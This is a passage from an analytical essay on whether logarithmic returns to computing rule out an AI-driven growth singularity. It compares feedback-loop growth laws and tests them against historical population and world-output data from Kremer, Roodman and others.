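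Ord applies a distinction from physics to such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used, which makes it a coordinate singularity. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates, so it is an essential singularity. An infinite mean time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when we measure reliability as a percentage.

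The comparison has a limit, since a change of scale that maps an infinite range onto a finite one would remove any blow-up on paper. Whether a blow-up is physically possible depends on what the infinite value would require. An infinite mean time between failures requires zero mistakes, which does not conflict with physics, but infinite computing speed does, because it would require infinitely many calculations in a second.

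Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would perfectly complete the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might do harder work with much less compute. Ord also doubts that this measure could drive a feedback loop to infinity, because it describes how long a system can work, not how fast.

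### Fixing the scale by what intelligence does

One reply is that intelligence matters for its effects, so the effects should set the scale. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found that the Black-white gap, which had seemed to grow, was large but roughly constant. They say that such a method solves the problem only for people who accept the later outcome as the right metric.

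For technology, the obvious outcome to measure is research output, so we could define a system's intelligence as the percentage by which it would improve technology in a year. The premise f'/f = I then holds by definition, and the claim that I grows with log f becomes a testable claim about research.

However, the same system would probably achieve less as the easier discoveries ran out, so its measured intelligence would fall even though the system hadn't changed. To avoid this, we could test every system on the technology of one reference year. But the premise could then be false, instead of being true by definition, because a system's results on that year's problems might not match its results on later ones. Research output also needs a scale, since a count of discoveries and a percentage gain in chip speed could give different curves.

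The opposite choice is to define intelligence by its inputs, as the logarithm of the compute a standard method would need to match a given system. Altman's formula is then true by definition for that method, and all the uncertainty is in the premise that each extra unit of intelligence adds a fixed amount to technology's growth rate.

Many recent models measure computational efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency has a natural ratio scale, since doubling it lets the same hardware run twice as many copies of a system. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that made them more intelligent. But efficiency and general ability might not be similar measures in his sense, because even with unlimited compute, current methods might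 fail at tasks where no clear procedure can rate the answers.

Using research output as the scale also changes what we can conclude from the existing evidence. In the chess record, each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of about 242 Elo points, which multiplies strength by about four. Strength therefore rises roughly as the 0.6 power of computing power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that research ability follows the same pattern. Technology then grows as the double exponential of f' = k f log(f/c) if its growth rate is proportional to the rating, but follows f' = k f^1.6 if its growth rate is proportional to strength. With an initial growth rate of 2% a year, the second equation reaches infinity after about 83 years.

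These two laws differ in how much faster research goes when the researcher is stronger, so they are not the same process on different scales. Chess results cannot be used to choose between them.

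## What a logarithm does inside the feedback loop

Suppose that Altman's formula is exactly right. With convenient units,

I = log R

where I is intelligence and R is the quantity of resources, chiefly computing, that it runs on. The formula gives the intelligence that a stock of resources supports, but not how fast the stock grows. That depends on what intelligence contributes to research. The same logarithm can lead to growth barely faster than a straight line, to a double exponential, or to a blow-up.

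### Percentages and fixed amounts

The law f' = f log f comes from the premise that intelligence sets the growth rate of resources:

R'/R = I, so R' = R log R

For f' = f log f to describe real research, each advance would have to improve resources by a percentage, and the number of advances per year would have to rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in resources. For example, a system might find ten 1% improvements a year, fifteen with ten times the resources, and twenty with a hundred times.

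Kurzweil favoured this law, and *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* includes it as an exception to its main result. In that model, the growth rate of AI is proportional to the intelligence of the engineer who designs it. While the engineer is human, that intelligence is constant, so AI grows exponentially. In the paper's example, AI improves as fast as processors, doubling every 18 months, and starts in 2019 at a hundredth of the human level. It reaches the human level after about ten years and takes over as engineer. The growth law then becomes A' = kA², whose solution becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

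If the growth rate depends instead on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, A never becomes infinite. If both versions have the same growth rate when AI takes over, the logarithmic version will have brought AI to only about three times the human level by the time the hyperbola reaches infinity. Plain exponential growth would have brought it to 2.7 times.

Intelligence might instead add a fixed amount to resources:

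R' = I = log R

This equation is behind an argument in the second of Felten's 2018 posts for CITP. Having already dismissed growth faster than exponential, he pointed out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% never makes its owner suddenly rich. Even fast exponential growth can have gradual effects. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, without fundamentally changing human life. People don't value computing for its own sake, and turning it into things they do value, such as health, seems to bring sharply diminishing returns.

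Felten then asked whether designing machines might be like chess, his example of exponential inputs bringing only linear gains. Each doubling of the designing machine's intelligence would then add only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches about T log T after time T, which is "barely more than linear". Felten found this very plausible based on computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He admitted that nobody can know for sure, but put the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion.

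Felten's "intelligence" corresponds to R, because its logarithm measures how well the machine designs. If R starts at 10 and initially grows by 1 a year, it takes 55 years to reach 100 and another 340 to reach 1,000. Without any feedback, those steps would take 90 and 900 years. The feedback shortens both steps, but each tenfold increase still takes much longer than the one before.

Felten's conclusion depends on how each correct design choice improves chips, as well as on the logarithm. Suppose a computer designs chips by testing every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so a thousand times the computing lets it settle only about ten more choices a year. This kind of diminishing return is typical in complexity theory. If each correct choice makes chips 1% faster, the growth rate R'/R is proportional to log R, and R grows double exponentially.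 If each correct choice adds a fixed number of operations per second, R' is proportional to log R, which is Felten's equation. We can't tell from chess or complexity theory which of these is right.

Moore's law, Felten's main example of exponential growth, is some evidence that a unit of design work increases chip speed by a percentage. If it added a fixed amount instead, chips could have improved exponentially only if the amount of design work had grown just as fast.

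### A toy model and the replies to it

Felten's equation also appears in *Takeoff Speed* (2018), a post by the computer scientist Aaron Roth about a simple model of self-improving AI, which he shared on the forum LessWrong. Roth began with a story by Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex. In the story, an AI at first makes a breakthrough every nine days. Each one makes it about 10% faster, so the next comes sooner, and by the end of March it is making one every second.

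This loop is hyperbolic, although Alexander and Roth both describe it as exponential. If each wait is a tenth shorter than the one before, the waits add up to no more than 90 days, however many there are.

Roth wanted to know how much such a story depends on the returns to research. In his model, an AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence is a function of all the research so far. Writing Q for accumulated research,

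Q' = I and I = f(Q)

The results depend on the function f.

- If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, both grow exponentially. In Roth's simulation, intelligence doubles at every step and has more than 300 digits after 1,000 steps.
- If intelligence is proportional to Q^(2/3), it grows roughly as the square of time.
- If it is proportional to √Q, it grows in a straight line.
- If it is log Q, it has not reached 17 after a million steps. Reaching 30 would take about 370 billion.

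When intelligence is the logarithm of accumulated research, Q, the model becomes Q' = log Q, which is Felten's equation. Q grows almost linearly, so its logarithm, intelligence, looks almost stationary. Q still reaches about 15 million units in the first million steps.

Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires research to have no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He noted that a power of Q above 1 would give a real singularity, so his model produces exponential growth only when the power is exactly 1.

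A commenter whom other readers call Paul disputed this reading, arguing that proportional returns are not an extreme case because a clever trick more naturally improves efficiency by 10% than by one unit. In semiconductors, he wrote, research investment had grown exponentially, but much more slowly than output. Output would then grow as research raised to a power above 1, which in Roth's model leads to a blow-up. Roth agreed that feedback strong enough for exponential growth is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply performance, and said he had not thought of this.

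Alexander's story already contains that assumption. If each breakthrough makes the AI 10% faster, its speed after Q breakthroughs is 1.1^Q, an exponential function of accumulated research. Roth's most optimistic example without a singularity was I = Q, so the returns in his model were much weaker than those in the story.

Paul's other objection concerned capital. Roth's AI can only do research, whereas an economy can also build more machines. In standard models of economic growth, output is the amount of capital multiplied by a technology factor, and people can invest it in either machines or research. Let K be the number of machines and suppose half of output goes to each use. If technology is Q^ε for some small positive ε, then

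K' = Q' = ½ K Q^ε

Machines and research grow together, so K is about equal to Q for large values, and Q' is proportional to Q^(1+ε). Q then reaches infinity in finite time for any positive ε, even 0.01. Roth's model without capital gives only slow polynomial growth for the same small ε. Paul thought the need to build machines might make a singularity take years rather than weeks, but that this didn't much change the conclusion.

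He didn't discuss logarithmic returns, but if technology equals log Q, the same steps make Q' proportional to Q log Q, which gives double-exponential growth. Reinvesting capital therefore turns Felten's near-straight line into f' = f log f, which doesn't blow up in finite time. This assumes that machines can build more machines at a constant cost. If chips or electricity become scarce, K grows more slowly than Q and the result is closer to Roth's.

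### When resources do the research

In all of these equations, the logarithm slows growth because intelligence limits research. Suppose instead that intelligence rises at a speed set by the amount of computing at work:

I' = R

The derivative of log R is R'/R, so this means R'/R = R, or

R' = R²

Resources become infinite in a finite time (they blow up), even though intelligence is still exactly the logarithm of resources. Moravec's case V = e^W is the same, with knowledge in place of intelligence. If R starts at 10 and initially grows by 10% a year, the blow-up comes in year ten. Intelligence, measured as a base-ten logarithm, rises from 1 to 2 in nine years, to 3 in the next eleven months and to 4 about a month later.

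The logarithm doesn't affect the outcome because nothing in the loop depends on it. Computing produces the discoveries, each discovery improves computing by a percentage, and intelligence is only a description of the total.

This could happen in real research if AI systems used extra computing to run more copies instead of a larger model. Altman's formula describes the intelligence of one model. With a thousand times the computing, developers could train and run a larger, somewhat more intelligent model, or run a thousand copies of the current one. If the copies work on separate problems and never duplicate one another's results, they do a thousand times as much research.

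One of Felten's readers, Michael Morehouse, raised a similar point in a comment at CITP, asking why it isn't explosive to make endless copies of a nearly perfect chess program. Felten replied that people could make as many as they liked, but that this would change human life very little. That is right for chess, where a million copies play no better than one. In research, though, the copies can try different ideas, even if many of them turn out to be duplicates or useless.

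Whether the logarithm restrains the loop depends on how well research divides into parallel tasks. If each doubling of the number of copies less than doubles research output, research speed might grow as R^c for some c between 0 and 1. The growth law is then R'/R = R^c, which still blows up in finite time.

### Research speed and economic value

We get the same equation for a single mind if each additional unit of intelligence multiplies the speed of research:

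R'/R = e^(cI)

Since I = log R, e^(cI) is R^c. The growth law is therefore

R' = R^(1+c)

which blows up for every positive c. For example, if each tenfold increase in resources doubled the speed of research, c would be about 0.3. With an initial growth rate of 10% a year, the blow-up would be 33 years away.

This is true only if each step up in intelligence multiplies a researcher's speed by a constant factor, rather than adding a constant amount. The chess record cannot show which of these happens. To find out, one would have to give the same research problems to systems of different intelligence and measure how fast each made progress.

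Altman makes a similar claim in the third of his *Three Observations*. He writes that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and infers that there is no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially in the near future.

The weaker claim is that value is exponential in intelligence. Value is then e^(cI) = R^c, so spending ten times as much multiplies value by 10^c. If c is 0.5, value rises only 3.2-fold, and each round of investment returns less per dollar than the last. If c is 1, value grows in proportion to spending, and if c is above 1, it grows faster. Super-exponential value, such as e^(I²), eventually grows faster than any fixed power of R. Altman's conclusion about investment would follow if resources were already above the level where value starts to grow faster than cost.

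The post gives no measurements for the third observation. Its main example is a software agent that can do a junior engineer's work, and Altman imagines a thousand and then a million of them. But this example concerns the number of agents, and a million equally able agents are normally worth at most a million times as much as one. It does not show that a more intelligent agent is worth exponentially more.

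Felten's remarks on computing suggest otherwise. If the value of computing had risen with only the square root of its power, a ten-billion-fold improvement would have made it 100,000 times as valuable. Felten saw no gain of that size in people's lives. His judgement is also an impression, and it concerns computing in general. The history of computing is only a rough guide to AI, whose value might jump when a system first becomes good enough to do a job without supervision.

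Even if Altman is right about economic value, it is different from research speed. An AI that becomes reliable enough for customer service could suddenly earn billions of dollars without making any chip faster. A new training method might have no direct customers but double the efficiency of every later system. Altman also expects scientific progress to be much faster, but he presents this as a separate effect of AI.

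Value can still feed back into the loop through money. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of the value it creates on computing, at constant prices. If value is R^c, then

R' = s R^c

where s depends on the share and the price. This blows up only if c is above 1. With c = 0.5, resources grow as the square of time. By contrast, if R^c is the speed at which research improves resources by a percentage, any positive c is enough. Altman's claim, read literally, exceeds both thresholds at high levels of intelligence. But spending also runs into limits that research speed does not, since a company's revenue cannot exceed the income of the whole economy, and prices rise when chip factories cannot keep up.

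### Ideas that get harder to find

So far, the same amount of research always brings the same improvement, whether as a percentage or as a fixed amount. Economists usually allow for fishing-out, the tendency of ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With β for its strength, the premise that intelligence sets the growth rate becomes

R'/R = I × R^(−β)

With β = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold rise in R cuts the percentage gain from a given amount of intelligence to a tenth.

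The solution follows from tracking S = R^β. The growth rate of S is β times that of R, so S'/S = β log R/S. Since β log R is log S, this simplifies to

S' = log S

which is Felten's equation again. S therefore grows as about t log t, and R as about (t log t)^(1/β). This is slower than exponential for any positive β, because any fixed power of t log t eventually falls behind an exponential.

In this family, β = 0 gives f' = f log f, which grows as a double exponential, and β = 1 gives Felten's equation, R' = log R. In effect, Felten assumes that whenever machines become twice as good, a further 1% improvement becomes twice as hard.

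Thorstad's two arguments from diminishing returns, taken together, fit this equation best, although he doesn't write one.

Fishing-out combined with a logarithm restricts growth much more than fishing-out alone. Ord describes a model in which AI systems are as good as human researchers and the amount of AI labour is proportional to computational efficiency. The growth exponent p is then 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well research divides among many researchers. Fishing-out prevents a blow-up only if β is at least as large as λ, so the result depends on estimates of both. When research effort rises only with log R, any positive β prevents a blow-up, whatever the value of λ, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than every positive power.

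Fishing-out may take a long time to slow growth. The growth rate, log R × R^(−β), keeps rising until log R reaches 1/β. With β = 0.05, this happens when R is about 485 million. If R starts at 10 and grows by 10% a year, its growth rate rises for 69 years, to 36% a year, before it starts to fall. If technology reached a physical limit during those 69 years, nobody would ever see fishing-out slow growth. With β = 0.5 and the same starting point, the growth rate falls from the start.

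The next table compares the five premises. Intelligence is the logarithm of resources in every row. R starts at 10, and the constants make it grow by 10% a year at first, with c = 0.5 and β = 0.5.

| Premise | Growth law, without constants | Long-run growth of R | R in year 10 | R in year 50 | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sets the growth rate: R'/R = I | R' = R log R | double exponential | 35 | about 590 million | No |
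| Intelligence sets the absolute increase: R' = I | R' = log R | about t log t | 22 | 90 | No |
| Resources set the speed at which intelligence rises: I' = R | R' = R² | 1/(t* − t) | no finite value | – | Yes, in year 10 |
| Research speed is exponential in intelligence: R'/R = e^(cI) | R' = R^(1+c) | 1/(t* − t)^(1/c) | 40 | – | Yes, in year 20 |
| Intelligence sets the growth rate, with fishing-out: R'/R = I × R^(−β) | R' = R^(1−β) log R | about (t log t)^(1/β) | 26 | about 320 | No |

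An ordinary exponential with the same start reaches 27 in year 10 and about 1,480 in year 50. Fishing-out at this strength therefore makes a self-improving AI slower than a fixed group of researchers who raise technology by a steady 10% a year. In year 10, the four finite values are all between 22 and 40, so the curves would differ modestly in the early record, even though one of them reaches infinity only ten years later.

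### Researchers who help one another

The logarithm can also enter the loop without describing intelligence at all. Ord considers a population of A AI researchers who work to increase their own number. Each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A, because a larger community gives its members slightly more useful results to build on, or because it has weak economies of scale. Adding up the contributions of all A researchers gives

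A' = k A log A

A researcher in a community of a million would contribute twice as much as one in a community of a thousand. If researchers didn't help one another, each would contribute the same amount regardless of the community's size, and A would grow exponentially.

This version accounts for both factors, unlike Kurzweil's network argument. The factor A comes from the number of researchers, and the factor log A comes from the help they give one another.

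However, the version needs each researcher to add a fixed number of new researchers, apart from the logarithm, however many already exist. This suits researchers who build machines one at a time. A better algorithm is different, because every copy can use it. If it lets the same hardware run 1% more copies, it adds ten researchers to a community of a thousand and ten thousand to a community of a million. The growth rate is then proportional to A log A, so that

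A' = k A² log A

which blows up.

Fishing-out could bring this back to Ord's law. If ideas become harder to find with strength β, the equation is

A' = k A^(2−β) log A

At β = 1, the exponent of A is 1 and A grows as a double exponential. At β = 0.9, the exponent is 1.1 and A reaches infinity in finite time. At β = 1.1, the exponent is 0.9 and A grows more slowly than an exponential.

This weakens Ord's argument that f' = f log f needs no fine-tuning when separate mechanisms supply the two factors. Once improvements spread to every copy, fishing-out must also cancel that advantage exactly for the law to hold. When the logarithm instead measures intelligence, and resources improve by percentages, β must be exactly zero. Near the boundary, though, the three outcomes would stay similar for a long time, so a process with β near 1 could follow a double exponential over any range that technology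 covers.

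## Hyperbolic growth in population and economic output

Ord's AI researchers work to increase their own number. Humans have done much the same for most of their history, by inventing better ways to produce food, which fed more people. World population and output also have the longest records of any growing quantities that depend on ideas, so they are an obvious place to look for f' = f² or f' = f log f.

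### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may deal with nature more effectively than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, N. They collected 24 estimates of N from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that seemed to copy one another, and fitted the curve

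N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. This curve solves a power law with growth exponent p = 2.01, which is almost exactly f' = f². Each doubling takes about half the time that remains. They fitted only a power law, so their paper offers no comparison with f' = f log f.

They claimed that Charlemagne would have found the date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula, run backwards, puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. According to *Time*, von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to show that people would have to control their numbers, and the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children.

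The table compares the formula with later figures. The figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the 1998 figure from DeLong (1998), and the 2023 figure from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
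| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | about 6 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.06 |

For early October 2026, with the date about five weeks away, the formula gives more than a trillion people.

For thirty years the actual population was larger than the formula implied. It grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied 1.6%. The two rates were about equal in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the actual rate was 1.8% and the formula's was 2.4%. The actual population fell below the formula's in the 1990s, and the gap then widened quickly. This helps explain why researchers date the end of hyperbolic growth so differently. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* puts it after 2000, whereas *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts it around 1950 and adds that population at first rose slightly above the old curve.

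### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer used two assumptions to explain why population might follow such a law. The first is that technology limits population. Whenever people can produce more than they need to live, the population grows until the surplus is gone, as Thomas Malthus argued. The second is that one person's idea can benefit everyone. The plough only has to be invented once, however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast.

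Let A be the level of technology. In the simplest case the land feeds a number of people proportional to A, so population and technology have the same growth rate. The second assumption makes that rate proportional to N:

N'/N = A'/A = gN

where g measures how inventive each person is. Multiplying by N gives

N' = gN²

which reaches infinity in finite time.

In Kremer's own version, each extra worker on the same land also adds less output than the last. Output is A N^α, with α below 1, so income per person is A N^(α−1). If population always adjusts until this income is just enough to live on, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth law becomes N' = 3gN², so only the constant changes.

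This is the premise behind f' = f² with the number of people in place of intelligence, so nobody has to become cleverer. To get f' = f log f from the same model, the world's output of ideas would have to rise only with the logarithm of its population, so that 100 million people would produce only a third more ideas than one million. Duplicated ideas might reduce the benefit of a larger population, but duplication would have to be extreme to reduce it that much.

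The blow-up also occurs under some weaker assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^α, or about N^(2/3), and p is about 1.67. This assumption gave very slow growth when research rose only with a logarithm. Here it only delays the blow-up, because the number of inventors keeps pace with technology.

### Kremer's tests

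If the model is right, a plot of population growth rate against population should be a straight line through zero. Kremer tested this with 37 periods, starting a million years ago. The annual growth rate rose by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03, and the line passed through zero within the margin of error. The line explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods, whose averages are more reliable, receive more weight. Data from 200 BC onwards gave nearly the same slope, as did two of three other sets of population estimates, while the third gave a steeper one.

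Kremer also estimated the power of N to which the growth rate is proportional. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the period and the weighting, giving a growth exponent p between 1.9 and 2.4. All these values imply a blow-up, although he warned that the data do not determine the power very precisely.

Measurement errors are large for early periods, but Kremer points out that random errors should weaken the relationship he found. If the population estimate for one date is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so low populations appear to grow quickly. The early growth rates may be wrong by a large factor, but they were certainly tiny. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% between then and the year 1, and 0.07% from then until 1600.

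Population and its growth rate rose together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, since many other things also increased over the past ten thousand years. Kremer's other test therefore compares places at the same date. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Their inhabitants started with similar technology and, he assumes, similar population densities, so the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster. The table shows his figures for about 1500, soon after Columbus restored contact.

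| Region | Area (million km²) | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be one in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

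This is good evidence that population matters, but five cases can't show much about the form of the law. Any law in which growth rates rise with population, including f' = f log f, predicts the same order. Kremer's exact equation predicts the sizes less accurately. When he chose the constant to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. This fit also required each billion people to raise growth by about six times as much as in his regressions. He suggests that differences in land quality or errors in the early estimates may be responsible.

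### Does f' = f log f fit the population record?

Kremer adapted his model from one Lee published in 1988, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that the solutions are double exponentials. With population as the only variable, Lee's equation would be N' = kN log(N/c), which is f' = f log f with its constants included. Roodman writes that only Kremer applied a model of this type to data with econometric methods, and by then Kremer had replaced the logarithms with powers. Double exponential growth driven by the level of population needs to be treated separately from double exponential growth driven by the date.

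Kremer's regressions test the first form indirectly. He fitted growth as a constant plus a multiple of N^b. A value of b near zero would have suggested a logarithm, because a small power of N can closely resemble one. His weighted estimates of b were 1.03 and 1.22, both far from zero given standard errors of about 0.1.

Kremer's population table shows why. All growth rates below are in per cent a year, and the actual ones are averages over the period after each date. The second-to-last column uses his slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people. The last column is the straight line in log N that f' = f log f requires, drawn through the figures for 1500 and 1900.

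| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth | Proportional to N | Straight line in log N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 | −1.78 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.68 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 | 1.10 |

Between 1500 and 1900, the logarithmic law fits at least as well as Kremer's. Extended from 1900, it gives 2.6 billion people in 1950, and the actual figure was 2.5 billion. But under this fit, population should shrink whenever it is below a threshold, c, of about 240 million, and the world's population grew for thousands of years while far below that level. If the threshold is lowered to 4 million and the law is made to match the growth rate of 1960, it gives growth of more than 1% a year at the time of Christ, about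 twenty times the actual rate. No single version of f' = f log f comes close to fitting the whole period.

The same law gives 6.3 billion people for 2023. That is much closer to the actual population than the doomsday formula's 47 billion, but it is not evidence for the logarithm, because growth slowed when families had fewer children.

The second form, in which growth depends on the date, is harder to exclude. Kremer reports that an exponential function of the year can "drive out" population in his regressions for some choices of its constant, meaning that population no longer helps to explain growth once the function is included. If growth did depend on the date in this way, population would follow a double exponential like the one in Kurzweil's model with outside resources. Kremer replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period, so it is unclear what could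 have driven such growth. This is a reasonable argument for his mechanism, but in making it he concedes that the time series alone cannot establish it.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's full model predicts that hyperbolic growth ends even without famine or a shortage of land. There is a limit to how fast population can grow, however much food there is. While technology improved slowly, population kept up with it and most people stayed poor. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise. Above some level of income, people have fewer children. Economists offer several reasons, including the higher value of parents' time and the wish to educate each child for longer.

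World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures that Roodman cites. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he calls this a reversal, because better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep used to lead to more people with much the same standard of living, and now lead to fewer children and higher living standards.

This cut the link from output to population, on which the feedback loop depended. Some of the additional wealth went into machines such as tractors, which could do the work of farm labourers but could not come up with new ideas. Rich countries also sent more people to university and employed more of them as researchers, which made up for part of the loss, but not enough to keep growth accelerating. World output grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s.

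The same reasoning suggests that total output may have accelerated along roughly the same curve before and after the Industrial Revolution. On this unusual view, the change was that output began to grow faster than the population, so growth made people richer instead of more numerous. The view depends on charts that cover thousands of years, on which a deviation lasting a century is hard to see.

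If wealth no longer produces more researchers by raising births, it might still do so by buying AI systems that can do research. A company could add these without waiting twenty years for a person to grow up. If the number of such systems rose in proportion to world output, Kremer's loop would be complete again, with p above 1 as long as ideas did not become too much harder to find. If additional output only made AI more intelligent, in proportion to the logarithm of spending, the loop would give f' = f log f instead. We can't tell from the population record which to expect, because it shows what happens when there are more minds of the same kind.

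### Roodman's fit to world output

Population is only part of the economy, so David Roodman fitted a growth law to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He also wanted to treat chance more carefully than Kremer had. An epidemic or a lucky invention changes the level of output, which changes all later growth, and a regression that adds a separate random error to each period misses this. Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment. In rough form it is

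growth rate = s y^B + δ + random shock

where y is output, s and B are constants, and δ covers steady gains or losses such as the wearing out of equipment. The growth exponent p is 1 + B.

With data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by nearly half. In the model, starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

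That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct. In a comment on the forum version of the essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a reader objected that anyone who assumes that growth depends on innovation, and innovation on population size, will derive an infinity with simple mathematics. The objection is partly right. These assumptions do not fix B, which the data could have put near zero, but once B is clearly positive, they make any outcome other than an explosion unlikely.

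Roodman's estimate of B is eleven standard errors from zero, which counts against f' = f log f for output too. The evidence is indirect, because the standard error is valid only if his description of the shocks is right.

Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predicted distributions. He had already used these observations to estimate the model, so this is not a test on held-out periods. The fit also looks almost too good, because only about a fifth of the observations would fall in that range if the model described the shocks correctly. Either real shocks were smaller than those in the model, or historians' estimates are smoother than the true values.

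The projected date also conflicts with recent growth. If shocks and δ are left out, output would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to blow up in 2047. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, with the same exponent, the blow-up would come around 2069. In an earlier abstract, Roodman suggested that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

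He regards the result as a reason to doubt that growth will stay steady, not as a forecast of infinite output. He argues that standard economic theory explains acceleration more easily than a constant growth rate. When technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs unless the economist assumes that one of them grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. In one of his simulations, the economy barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. When he lowers the starting level of technology, capital and skills by a third of one per cent, the economy never escapes poverty. If natural resources also depend on output, an explosion can turn into a collapse as the economy uses them up.

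### Weak data and separate eras

Ben Garfinkel has objected that the early data are too weak to support a law covering all of history. He has some grounds for this. Roman and Chinese censuses cover some regions, but Kremer's population estimates before 200 BC depend on archaeology, and Kremer has only two figures for the period from 300,000 BC to 25,000 BC.

Early output is even more uncertain. DeLong made one of the few output series that go back a million years. According to Hanson (2000), population growth had a simple linear relation to income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and DeLong filled a gap in his series by using this relation to estimate income for earlier periods. Some of the output figures are therefore calculated from population growth, so they can't serve as independent evidence that higher output makes population grow faster.

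Weak data undermine the estimates of p more than the case against f' = f log f. The only population facts that case needs are that the world once had far fewer than 240 million people and that their number grew, which nobody doubts. But it also assumes that one law held throughout. If the law changed around 1500, the earlier figures would not be evidence against f' = f log f after that date.

Robin Hanson instead models output over two million years as a sum of exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He identifies these modes with toolmaking, farming and industry. If 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% by 3%, total growth starts at 0.13% a year and reaches 2.3% after two centuries, because the faster part comes to dominate. Neither part has accelerated, and total growth can never exceed 3%. A finite number of modes cannot produce a singularity, although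 Hanson infers from the pattern that the next mode might double the economy in a matter of days. Roodman points out that an endless series of ever faster modes would still lead to a singularity.

Kremer's statistics do not settle whether the Industrial Revolution began a new era. A test for a break in 1800 finds none over his full sample, but can find one if the sample ends in 1960.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko also finds separate eras in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth*, which uses population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew exponentially, by a factor of e about every 2,800 years. The growth rate then began to increase with population, slowly enough that the blow-up would have come in 3130. Around 1693 the coefficient of N² roughly quadrupled, which moved the blow-up to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. On this reading, von Foerster's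 date depended on only the last three centuries of growth.

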